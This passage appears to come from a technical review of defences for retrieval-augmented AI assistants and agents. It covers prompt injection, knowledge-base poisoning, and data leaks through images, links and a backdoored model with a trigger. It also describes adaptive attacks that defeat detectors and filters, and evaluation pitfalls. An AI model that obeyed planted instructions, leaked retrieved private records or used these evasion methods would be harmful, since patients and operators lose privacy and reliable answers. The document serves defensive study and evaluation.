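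A hidden command in a passage might switch off the redaction, and Al Masoud and colleagues assume that the documents contain no such commands. Redaction can also fail against someone who already knows part of the answer. If the personnel manager asks what illness a named nurse has, and the system replies that "a nurse" has depression, the manager can still tell who is meant.

Shortening the passages isn't a good substitute. *RAG-CT* (2026) found that summarising retrieved text reduced leaks of personal information only marginally. A summary of a patient's record can still include their phone number.

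An answer screen also has to recognise the private text. In *RAGLeak* (2026), the attacker supplies a tampered model that behaves normally until a question contains a trigger, then writes the retrieved material in a disguised form. One test question was only about the dates of a golf championship, but the retrieved email also contained addresses and phone numbers, and the attacker's decoder recovered most of them from the disguised answer. A screen that looks for phone numbers would probably miss them in that form. An operator who downloads a model from an unknown publisher therefore can't rely on an answer screen to make the model safe.

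### Hiding the influence of one record

DP-SynRAG applies differential privacy once, to an artificial collection, but a system can also apply it each time it answers. One way is to split the documents into groups, have the model answer from each group separately, and choose among the answers partly at random. If v(a) is the number of groups that give answer a, a standard method chooses a with a probability proportional to

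exp(ε × v(a) / 2)

A patient whose record is in one group can change only one vote, so the probability of any answer changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

Suppose a doctor asks for the usual dose of a drug, and 38 of 40 groups answer 5 mg while two answer 10 mg. With ε = 1, the system almost certainly chooses 5 mg. With the stronger protection of ε = 0.1, it chooses 5 mg about 86% of the time, because the odds are exp(0.05 × 36), or about six to one.

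The system answers questions about a single record much less accurately. Suppose only one group holds the December ledger, and the system has to choose between the correct revenue, which has one vote, and a single wrong figure, which has none. It chooses correctly 62% of the time with ε = 1, and only 51% with ε = 0.1. A larger model wouldn't help, because the method deliberately hides the influence of the one record that contains the answer.

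Privacy loss also adds up within an answer if the system chooses it word by word. Xie and colleagues note that answers from DPVoteRAG, which uses voting for differential privacy, often lose coherence.

*VAGUE‐Gate*, by Hemmat, Moqadas and colleagues, makes the passages less specific instead. It drops words that contribute little, then paraphrases the rest with added randomness, up to a number of times that depends on ε. Like DP-SynRAG's artificial collection, the resulting passages may suit general questions but not one about a patient's exact dose.

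Mirabel aims only to hide whether a particular document is in the store. When it flags a question, it can withhold the matching document from the model, so the answer looks much as it would if the document weren't there. Because Mirabel raises so many false alarms, a doctor might often get an answer based on everything except her patient's record, which is more dangerous than an open refusal.

### Restricting output by its sources

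Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through each step, so the system can decide where an output may go without judging its wording. If a message m draws on sources x₁ to xₙ, the people who may read it are

readers(m) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

Suppose the assistant writes an email using the vendor's repair report, which anyone may read, and the ledger, which only accountants may read. Only accountants may then read the email. If a hidden instruction in the report makes the assistant address the email to the vendor, the system refuses to send it. The same rule would have stopped EchoLeak's image, because the image's URL contained internal material and pointed outside the company.

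CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the operator's policy before every tool call. FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and blocks actions that would break the policy.

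These systems give guarantees that don't depend on recognising an attack, but they are awkward to use. For example, an accountant may want to tell the vendor that the hospital has paid his invoice, but because that fact comes from the ledger, the rule blocks the message until somebody approves an exception. CaMeL also suits tasks that a model can plan before reading the documents. It is less well suited to the Hokkaido system, where each search depends on what the last one found. Labels that control who can read a document don't make it true, so a false repair report can still mislead the staff who are allowed to read it.

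Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. In CaMeL's own published results, an agent using it completed 53.6% of tasks when there was no attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and office work. In a separate experiment, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that an undefended agent completed 83.0%. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

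### Filters between an agent and its tools

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried a simpler approach, using a language model to filter data before and after each tool call. The outgoing filter compares the call with the user's task and removes private details the task doesn't need. For example, if a nurse asks the assistant to report a broken scanner, the filter should remove a patient's name from the message. The incoming filter rewrites the tool's output to leave out text that looks like an injected instruction. Neither filter requires retraining the agent.

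These are the results for the incoming filter with GPT-4o, on four benchmarks for agents that use tools:

| Benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, filtered | Tasks completed with no attack, undefended | Tasks completed with no attack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | No data | No data |
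| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The abstract's claim of "perfect security" on all four is too strong, given the 16.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remainder to the benchmark counting some harmless tool calls as successful attacks.

They warn that the benchmarks have other weaknesses. Agent Security Bench forces attackers' tools into the agent's selection. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25% with no defence. An agent could also get a perfect score for usefulness by calling every tool. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail the task. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent remains useful. Many of the attacks also rely on fixed phrases and tags that a language model can easily spot.

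Bhagwatkar and colleagues then wrote stronger attacks for one part of AgentDojo, including some that adapt to the defence. These attacks succeeded against the incoming filter 30% of the time, so an operator shouldn't use the zeros in the table to predict how often attacks will succeed.

There is less evidence for the outgoing filter, which matters more for preventing data theft. On AgentDojo, using it alone reduced attack success from 57.7% to 18.2%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 83.0% to 70.0%. With both filters, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 58.4% of tasks. The incoming filter had already stopped every attack in that test, so adding the outgoing one could only make the agent less useful. The outgoing filter might have helped against the stronger attacks, but the published results for those cover only the incoming filter.

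Both filters also rely on the user's task being trustworthy. In SearchLeak, the attacker wrote the text that served as the task, so a filter would have classed the email's title as necessary to complete it.

### Estimating risk or closing a channel

An injection classifier, SEAL-Tag and the filters around an agent's tools all estimate whether something is harmful, so an attacker who can keep trying will probably get through eventually. A rule that stops the browser from loading any outside images works regardless of how many times the attacker tries or how the attack is worded, so the attacker has to find a channel that the rule doesn't cover.

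In several of these cases, the rules were incomplete. Microsoft's list of permitted sites included services that forwarded requests, and Atlassian's search setting left the page-opening tool switched on. Varonis concludes that "blocking one exit does not eliminate the risk". This is a fair criticism of incomplete rules but a poor reason to prefer filters, because an engineer can list an assistant's tools and permitted sites and test each one, whereas nobody can list all the ways to word an injection. The list needs checking again whenever the vendor adds a feature.

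The hospital can easily close most of these channels. The assistant can do without images from the web. When it links to a source, the model can supply a document number and let ordinary software write the address, so the model can't put a diagnosis in the link. If staff don't need the assistant to open web pages, the operator should remove that tool and confirm that it is gone. If they do, the assistant can refuse to open addresses that the model composed. The operator can limit email to hospital addresses and have a person approve any other email after seeing the full message and the recipient. Approval works only if requests are rare, since a nurse who gets thirty a day will soon stop reading them.

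The hospital can't block answers altogether, because answering is the assistant's purpose. To keep private details out of them, it has to rely mainly on the permission filter, and use an answer screen to catch private details that come from passages with the wrong label.

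## Testing whether a defence holds against an informed attacker

Before the hospital relies on a filter, it needs to know how the filter performs against someone who knows it is there. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most published tests can't show this, because researchers run a fixed list of known attacks or a general attack program that takes no account of the defence. A vendor who wants to plant a false report can read about the filter and change his text to get past it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive. The ControlNet team tried a very mild adaptive attack when they swapped five words for synonyms.

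### The order of a sound test

The tester should first write down what the attacker can see and how many attempts he gets. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can access the model's parameters, those who can access its scores for each possible output, and those who see only its finished answers. A nurse at the hospital sees only the answers, and a vendor may not see even those. The tester should still assume that both know which filter the hospital uses, because such secrets rarely last.

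The number of rounds of attack can greatly change a test's result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a "sandwich" defence, which repeats the trusted instructions after the untrusted text. The leak rate was 0.4% over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277. The worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. According to the paper, tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk making a defence look much better than it is.

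Next, the tester sets the filter's threshold on one batch of harmless questions and keeps it fixed for the rest of the test. If she adjusts it after seeing the attacks, she is measuring a filter that the hospital could never have run. If the filter raises no false alarms on n harmless questions, she can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n, so she needs about 3,000 questions to show that the rate is under 0.1%. The same rule applies to a fixed set of attacks: if all 100 fail, the true success rate could still be 3%.

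The harmless questions used in the test should come from the hospital itself. *PIDS-Bench* describes a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but blocked about 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security, instructions and similar subjects. Changing the threshold would have helped little, because the detector gave many of these prompts scores as high as those it gave real attacks. Two other detectors flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts and almost no medical ones. A filter that works well for doctors may therefore wrongly flag harmless text from staff who handle the hospital's contracts.

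A defence can also introduce errors that don't show up in the attack success rate. In the protocol from *Prevented is Not Protected*, the tester asks each question four times, using clean and poisoned documents, each with the defence off and on. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, a version of TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 replies but introduced it into 20 others, so the number of replies with a false answer stayed at 60.

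The researchers then read those 40 cases. Sixteen of the 20 removals were genuine, but only six of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while doubting or rejecting it. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, it found 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The defence looked substantially successful by this measure, although it had looked useless under the earlier scoring. A simpler defence, a warning in the prompt about unreliable evidence, raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61.

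The attacker should start to adapt only after the tester has these figures, because she needs them to see what adaptation adds. She then tells him how the filter works and lets him revise his attack until he runs out of attempts. A revised attack should count only if the retriever still returns the text and the text still makes the false claim, a condition Kumar and Sahaym set in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. *GuardRAG* similarly measures how often at least three planted documents still reach the top ten. It also reports the share of genuine passages that the filter removes.

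Adaptive tests are now fairly cheap. Chen, Peng and colleagues report in *SecPO* (2026) that their version of an attack by Nasr and colleagues costs less than $200 for 80 tasks, with up to 800 attempts at each. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes eight full adaptive runs that took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. The same paper reports that fixed tests can rank two defences in the wrong order. A hospital that skips the adaptive test may therefore buy the worse one.

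### How many alarms are real

Suppose the hospital's staff ask the assistant 10,000 questions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The number of alarms each day is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 499.5 = 509

Only 9.5 of the day's alarms are real, or fewer than one in 50. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, staff spend more than 25 hours checking a day's alarms.

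| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | All alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499.5 | 509 | 2% |
| 1% | 99.9 | 109 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 19 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 10 | 90% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to 9.5/9,990, or just under 0.1%. If the hospital can tolerate only one alarm in five being real, a rate of 0.38% is low enough and gives about 48 alarms a day. That might be acceptable if an alarm only sends the question to a reviewer, but less so if it leaves a doctor without an answer.

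The table is generous to the filter because it keeps the detection rate at 95%, which would normally fall along with the false-positive rate.

Screening fewer questions can also raise the share of alarms that are real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's daily questions involve personnel files or outgoing email, and eight of the ten malicious questions are among them. If the original filter checks only those 1,000, it raises about 57 alarms, of which 7.6 are real. The share of real alarms rises from 2% to 13%, but the other two attacks go unscreened.

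The same paper points out that operators rarely know how common attacks are, so they should repeat the calculation for several rates. With 100 malicious questions a day, 16% of the original filter's alarms would be real, compared with 0.2% if there were one a day.

A 5% false-positive rate can also come from a filter that looks much better on paper. If a filter wrongly flags a share p of harmless passages, and the system checks N passages for each question, the chance of at least one false alarm is

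1 − (1 − p)^N

provided that the errors are independent. With p = 1% and five passages, that is 4.9%. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives a more extreme case, a 2,000-word document that a detector reads in 402 overlapping pieces. A 1% error rate for each piece means that the detector flags 98% of harmless documents of that length. An assistant that runs its own searches and reads 100 passages for one question would set off a false alarm 63% of the time. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of questions with five passages each, the filter has to be wrong about only one harmless passage in 5,000.

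### Test poison that is too easy to spot

Black-box PoisonedRAG's planted texts begin with the target question, so a filter can do well in tests by detecting the repeated question, even if it can't distinguish false claims from true ones. Kumar and Sahaym tested this on RAGuard, the filter that uses perplexity and similarity. They ran it on PoisonedRAG's own texts for Natural Questions, then deleted the question from the front of each text, changed nothing else, and ran it again. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened texts.

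| RAGuard | Question at the front | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| Miss rate | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| False-positive rate | 6.5% | 6.1% |

An attacker who has read about the filter could make the same change in seconds.

TrustRAG depended less on the repeated question, because it looks for groups of similar passages. Its released code removed 99% of the planted passages among the top five when they began with the question, and 85% when they didn't. The 99% figure doesn't show that TrustRAG can separate good passages from planted ones, because there were hardly any good ones to keep. In that test, all of the top five passages were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned nothing for 84.

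Length can also reveal planted texts. In one published test, every genuine passage was 100 words long and the planted ones were 119 to 162. Kumar and Sahaym found that word count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.999.

A survey of 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning found that eight definitely used planted texts that contained the target question, and five used texts with a telltale length or repetition. Two used some other construction, and the remaining six gave too little detail to classify. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would use in deployment.

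A low miss rate means very little without the rate at which the defence discards genuine passages. On a collection of financial documents, the researchers' version of TrustRAG's first stage missed under 1% of the planted passages but also discarded 66.5% of the genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym say that a filter that catches everything by blocking most of what arrives is not a detector.

### How a good ranking can produce bad decisions

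AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay high while a filter's decisions fail. Suppose a filter blocks everything above 0.5, and an attacker changes how he writes his texts:

| Passage | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine report A | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Genuine report B | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Planted report A | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Planted report B | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Both planted reports score higher than both genuine ones before and after the change, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 each time. But the miss rate rises from 0% to 100%, because both planted reports now score below the threshold.

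Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter that learned to associate short length with planted medical texts. When they padded the planted texts to a normal length with scrambled words, the filter's miss rate at the original threshold rose from zero to 98.6%, although its AUROC was still 0.953. With a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine passages, it would have missed only 32.1% of the padded texts. An operator could therefore recover much of the loss by changing the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

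RAGuard's failure was worse. Without the repeated question, it missed 79.6% of planted texts even at a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine passages, so changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem. To know which kind of failure to expect, an operator needs the AUROC and the miss rates at the deployed threshold and at a fixed false-positive rate.

The study has serious limits, most of which Kumar and Sahaym state themselves. Each result is based on 40 test questions, and the stores held only 21,000 to 34,000 documents. The tests used one retriever and no reranker. Kumar and Sahaym had to rebuild RAGuard from its published description, and they generated the planted texts from templates for three of the four collections. They set several thresholds using at most 200 genuine passages, so a 1% false-positive rate depended on the two highest scores in the sample.

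Their two warning signs, a repeated question and an unusual length, helped to predict which collections filters would handle easily. But the signs gave the wrong prediction in 40 of 90 comparisons involving a particular filter and attack. The researchers also didn't test whether filters can distinguish poison from a genuine correction, which a hospital would badly want to know. The RAGuard result is still persuasive because the test used the original attack's texts and changed only one thing about them.

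### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) attacked 12 published defences. Some were designed to protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce harmful content. None was designed specifically to protect against knowledge poisoning.

Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed a text, saw how the defended system responded, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write new ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways: using calculations on the model's parameters, reinforcement learning, a search led by a language model, or human contestants. For each defence, they picked the automated method they thought most likely to work.

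| Type of defence | Number tested | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Special wording in the prompt | 3 | Succeeded 95–99% of the time |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | Succeeded 96–100% of the time |
| Separate detector | 4 | Succeeded 71–94% of the time |
| Check that relies on a secret | 2 | Succeeded 95% of the time against one and always got past the other |

Attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero in the original tests. Against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of the SecAlign training method, the success rate rose from 2% for a fixed attack to 96% for an adaptive one. StruQ failed in every case tested.

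More than 500 people entered the human contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run of up to 800 attempts. Still, a hospital that tests only with software will probably miss attacks that a determined person would find.

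These results are deliberately worst-case. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the detectors, their search for a working attack used the detector's confidence scores. The attack would be much harder for a vendor who has only one repair report to work with and can't see the filter. The models tested also date from 2025. The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks.

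Other teams have found the same pattern. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and got past each of them more than half the time. For retrieval systems, *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested its own layered defence against an attacker it describes as adaptive but minimal. Even against that attacker, the defence performed considerably worse than in the ordinary tests.

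Newer models resist old attacks much better, but attackers have also improved. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks collected from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They built an attacker from many AI agents that work in teams and share notes, and tested it on 100 new scenarios. It could still reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks.

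The attacker's goal in those scenarios was a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording a health measurement when the user had asked to book a tutor. Because the action was harmless, the test shows whether the model obeys the attacker when its training to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help. The results therefore probably overstate how often the same models would do something plainly harmful. The researchers also switched off the extra protections around the Gemini models, so a finished product should resist these attacks better.

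### Whether an imperfect filter still raises the attacker's costs

Supporters of filters can reply that a lock doesn't have to be unbreakable to be worth fitting. If a filter makes an attack slow or expensive enough, many attackers will give up. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this and call detectors "useful—but limited", since they stop some unsophisticated attacks. They didn't set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, but they did count attempts. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo:

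| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

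Every detector raised the number of attempts an attack needed to succeed. PIGuard raised the median most, from 13 to 46, and in 29% of scenarios the attack never succeeded. The median leaves out those failures, so it understates how much PIGuard helped. But the agent completed barely half as many tasks with PIGuard as without it, so it would be much less useful to the hospital.

For an automated attacker, 46 attempts isn't many. In *PIArena* (2026), an attack averaged 1.0 to 4.6 rounds per example, depending on which of seven defences it faced, and took about eight seconds per example. Against most of the seven, the attack needed almost no extra effort.

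Evidence from the human contest is mixed. MELON, which runs the model a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions, lowered the share of successful submissions for five of six models. For one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would make an attacker work far harder. With PromptGuard, however, the share was higher for five of six models. A filter that only blocks things can't help the attacker, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had. Contest figures like these are therefore a poor guide to how much harder a filter makes an attack.

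There is better evidence that a model's own resistance makes an attacker work harder. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the adaptive attacker needed 10 rounds to get the worst possible leak from Gemini and GPT-5.4. Against Claude, it took 300 rounds to get its most serious leak, which still fell short of full disclosure.

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of a successful attack in dollars. Their method, SecPO, generates strong injections during training and teaches the model to answer as it would have without them. On 80 AgentDojo tasks, an attacker allowed 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the SecPO model, compared with 78.8% against a model trained with Meta-SecAlign. The average cost of a successful attack was $34.90 against SecPO, up from $5.92. The $34.90 figure is rough because only seven attacks succeeded, and it excludes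 spending on the 73 tasks where the attacker failed. SecPO also depends on the system correctly labelling which text the model may trust.

Whether $35 deters an attacker depends on how much they stand to gain. It might put off a job applicant who wants to hide a line in her CV, but not a criminal who hopes to redirect a supplier's payment. The price may also fall. Kurakin and colleagues found that every model they tested became significantly less resistant as the attacking model became more capable.

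Where the attacker makes his failed attempts also matters. Anyone can download PromptGuard and practise on it at home, so the hospital sees only the finished attack. If he has to practise on the live assistant, the hospital may notice him. It could, for example, suspend an account pending review after five alarms in a day. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts, many of which set off the filter, would then usually lose access before finding one that works. If no one watched the alarms, the same filter would delay him by only a few minutes.

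With the 5% false-positive rate from the earlier example, though, a doctor who asks 40 harmless questions in a day would set off two false alarms on average and would reach five about one day in 20, so the hospital would suspend its busiest doctors every few weeks. With a rate of 0.1%, these suspensions would almost never happen.

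## Measuring the research gap and explaining it

Few published defences monitor each user over many questions, as a hospital does when it suspends accounts after five alarms. This is relevant to a claim Yao and colleagues made in April 2025. They accepted that others had studied prompt injection, poisoning and guardrails, but found no "comprehensive research on controlling inbound/outbound query flows to mitigate these threats".

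The word "comprehensive" makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can call any single filter partial. Yao and colleagues also gave little evidence for the claim. Their review of earlier work covers general guardrails and attacks on language models but no defences built for RAG, although RobustRAG had been public since May 2024 and TrustRAG since January 2025.

### How the survey chose its 135 studies

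The survey by Xu and colleagues allows a better test. It covers work first made public between May 2020 and April 2026. They searched five databases for papers with a RAG term and a security term in the title or abstract and found 17,256 records, or 8,262 after merging duplicates. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and then the full texts, leaving 552 eligible papers. Experts chose 132 of these, and following citations added three more.

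The experts therefore left out 420 of the eligible papers, about three-quarters. They chose papers that added something distinct, such as a new mechanism or threat, so the counts measure the variety of ideas better than the amount of work. For example, ten similar permission filters might appear as one. Xu and colleagues warn that their figures show structural patterns, not exact measurements of the field.

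ControlNet isn't among the 135, although it appeared within the period and its title and abstract contain the search terms. ARBITER, which checks questions, retrieval and answers in turn, is also missing. ControlNet's omission matters to anyone using the survey to judge the claim, because the claim comes from the ControlNet paper.

### Attacks and defences at each stage

Of the 135 studies, 64 mainly present attacks, 56 mainly present defences and 15 mainly evaluate them:

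| Stage | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 1 | 21 |
| Confidentiality | 16 | 19 |

Xu and colleagues place each paper at the first point where its attack or control acts, so the top row doesn't mean that 38 attacks have no defence. A poisoned repair report enters through the store, so the attack counts there even if a filter could stop it after retrieval. The same rule explains why the third row has only one attack. Phantom and ConfusedPilot both put commands in the prompt, but they count as attacks on the knowledge base because the attacker first has to plant a document.

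Grouping the papers by what they protect makes more sense. Five of the defences at the retrieval and prompt stages, including SD-RAG and SEAL-Tag, protect private data. With these five moved to the confidentiality group, there are 32 defences against false or malicious content and 48 attacks that use it, and 24 defences of private data and 16 attacks on it. Document screening is therefore well studied, and defences of confidentiality aren't rare.

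Another review gives a less favourable balance for privacy. *SoK* (2026), by Bodea and colleagues, classifies 72 papers on privacy in RAG as attacks, mitigations or neither. Nouyep and colleagues cite a split of 56% attacks and 36% defences, or about 40 and 26 papers, in a privacy collection of that size, apparently the same one. Bodea and colleagues also include papers on adversarial manipulation, which may explain some of the difference between the reviews. Both reviews include a similar number of defences, so defences don't seem rare, but whether they outnumber attacks depends on the review.

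The evidence for a shortage at ingestion is more convincing. Of the four defences in the top row, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers deal with where documents come from, while RAGForensics and one other trace a wrong answer back to the passage responsible. Only two of the 56 therefore focus on protecting the store before something goes wrong. A hospital looking for research on how well an approval queue for vendors' reports works will find very little.

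Nouyep and colleagues found a similar concentration in their collection of 43 publications, of which 31 present attacks and nine present defences. Documents were the entry point for 16 of the 38 attacks they catalogued. They also note that many countermeasures come from the closing sections of attack papers and have not been systematically tested, and that attackers have already bypassed several.

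This imbalance also appears outside RAG. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists the attack and defence papers cited by surveys across AI security. Four surveys of language models cited between 0.8 and 5.1 attack papers per defence paper. The ratios from Xu and colleagues (1.1) and Nouyep and colleagues (3.4) both fall within that range. Some of the apparent neglect of RAG defences is therefore common to the whole field.

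### Protection over many questions

The largest imbalance between attacks and defences is in scope. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on a target known in advance, such as one question or one patient's record, from attacks on unknown future questions or on a collection the attacker explores as the attack proceeds. The broader type accounts for 31 of the 64 attacks (48%), but only two of the 56 defences (4%), SEAL-Tag and DP-SynRAG, address it.

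The count of two reflects how researchers framed and tested their defences, and other defences may work just as well. AC-RAG is counted as a defence for known targets, but its permission filter keeps a doctor out of the ledger as reliably on her thousandth question as on her first. SAGE is also in the known-target group, although it replaces private documents with synthetic ones for every question, much as DP-SynRAG does. So is GMTP, although its inventors tested it on Phantom, which affects any question containing a trigger word. SEAL-Tag, on the other hand, may not belong among the two, because it wouldn't necessarily catch the accountant's subtraction.

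Even with these corrections, the gap is large. None of the 56 defences appears to work mainly by limiting how much of the store one user can reach. A permission filter doesn't stop a doctor from copying every record she is allowed to see. The gap is surprising, since such a limit is easy to describe and an operator could build it from ordinary logs.

### Sorting the defences by flow

The survey's classification scheme has no class for screening questions or answers. Its diagram of a RAG system includes a stage for the final response, but no group of defences belongs to that stage alone. Xu and colleagues also exclude general safety work, such as Llama Guard, and attacks confined to the user's prompt, which include most attempts to extract the system prompt. A low count of question filters would therefore result partly from the survey's own rules.

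The survey describes each defence in about a line, which is enough to sort them roughly by what they control. Some of the 56 defences protect data mainly through encryption, secure hardware or keeping it at separate sites. RemoteRAG, for example, protects questions sent to a cloud retrieval service.

| What the defence controls | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the store and their origins | 4 | D-RAG |
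| False or malicious text in retrieved passages | 28 | TrustRAG |
| Private details in passages | 4 | SD-RAG |
| Which passages a user may retrieve | 2 | AC-RAG |
| The user's question | 1 | Mirabel |
| The answer, during or after writing | 6 | SEAL-Tag |
| A substitute or altered collection | 3 | DP-SynRAG |
| Encryption, secure hardware or separate sites | 8 | RemoteRAG |

A close reading of all 56 papers would probably move a few of them to other rows. Ensemble Privacy Defense, for instance, hides signs that a document is in the store. It is grouped here with the answers, although its description doesn't make clear where it belongs. Nine of the 28 papers in the second row train or instruct the model to discount misleading text, so they aren't filters in the ordinary sense.

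Under the broad definition of query-flow control, which includes retrieved passages, 41 of the 56 defences qualify, so it is hard to say that researchers had neglected the subject. At least ten of the 56 were public before April 2025, and seven of those ten deal with retrieved passages or answers.

Only nine qualify under a narrower definition limited to users' questions, access rights and answers. Most of the six in the answer row change how the model chooses its words, as DPVoteRAG does by taking a vote across groups of documents. SEAL-Tag is the only one that clearly inspects a finished draft. The claim is therefore much better supported for checks on questions and answers than for checks on documents.

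Nouyep and colleagues provide some evidence of a shortage on the output side. Of the 12 risks they assign to the system's output, three have no listed countermeasure, the highest share for any part of the system. These are conflicts between passages, disguised advertising and a kind of refusal attack. But all three can begin with a planted document. Mu and colleagues list them among the attacks in SafeRAG, a benchmark that injects such material into the retrieved text. A hospital might stop the advertising by screening the vendor's report instead of the answer.

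Mu and colleagues' own review, from March 2026, examines 152 papers and does sort defences into an input side and an output side. Its value as a check is limited because its output side consists mainly of differential privacy, federated learning and masking. Federated learning keeps raw records at separate sites, which share only model updates or limited results. Masking replaces a patient's name with a placeholder before the model sees it and restores the name locally afterwards. Both reduce what the model can reveal, but neither checks whether a finished answer should go to the person asking. The closest thing to an outgoing filter is a system of software agents that remove unnecessary private details from the messages they send one another.

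The review lists ControlNet in its references but doesn't discuss it in the chapter on defences. In its chart of the literature, poisoning attacks make up 28.4%, defence frameworks 14.9% and privacy protection 10.4%. None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of papers out of 152, but they match 19, 10 and 7 out of 67, so the chart probably covers a smaller set. Mu and colleagues conclude that researchers have focused more on finding attacks than on unifying defences, which agrees with the "comprehensive" part of the claim.

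### Possible reasons for the gap

Several explanations are plausible, but few have direct support. In this table, "documented" means that sources show the factor exists, and "inferred" means that its effect on research is a reasonable guess.

| Proposed reason | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys leave out general model safety | Documented | Xu and colleagues; Palanisamy and colleagues |
| Benchmarks use fixed questions | Documented; effect inferred | Xu and colleagues |
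| Few datasets have several user roles | Inferred | Yao and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| Researchers find attacks more rewarding | Inferred | Nouyep and colleagues |
| Researchers are moving to agents | Documented; effect inferred | Yao and colleagues; Mu and colleagues |
| Adaptive attacks discourage defence work | Unsupported | None |
| Commercial filters are closed to study | Unsupported | None |

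The best-supported reason for the gap is that reviewers define the field in ways that leave out relevant work published under other names. Palanisamy and colleagues, whose scheme does have a stage for processing questions, exclude papers that cover only general language-model capabilities. Xu and colleagues exclude general work on safety and privacy. Xu's list also lacks CaMeL and FIDES, which offer some of the strongest controls on outgoing data but protect agents in general. Xu and colleagues had to add Greshake's founding paper on indirect injection by following citations, perhaps because it doesn't call its subject RAG.

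This makes the gap look larger than it is, but a gap remains because a general filter may not work as well in a retrieval system. She et al. showed that harmless encyclopedia passages changed guardrails' verdicts. Researchers still need to test general filters with retrieved text and several kinds of user.

Only one of the survey's 15 evaluation studies centres on attacks with a broad scope. This benchmark, by Qi and colleagues and formally published in July 2026, measures how much of an unknown collection an attacker can recover. The other 14 studies mainly use fixed questions or records. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* shows how strongly researchers follow an established test. It examines 21 evaluations of poisoning defences, 11 of which used exactly 100 target questions per dataset, the same number as PoisonedRAG.

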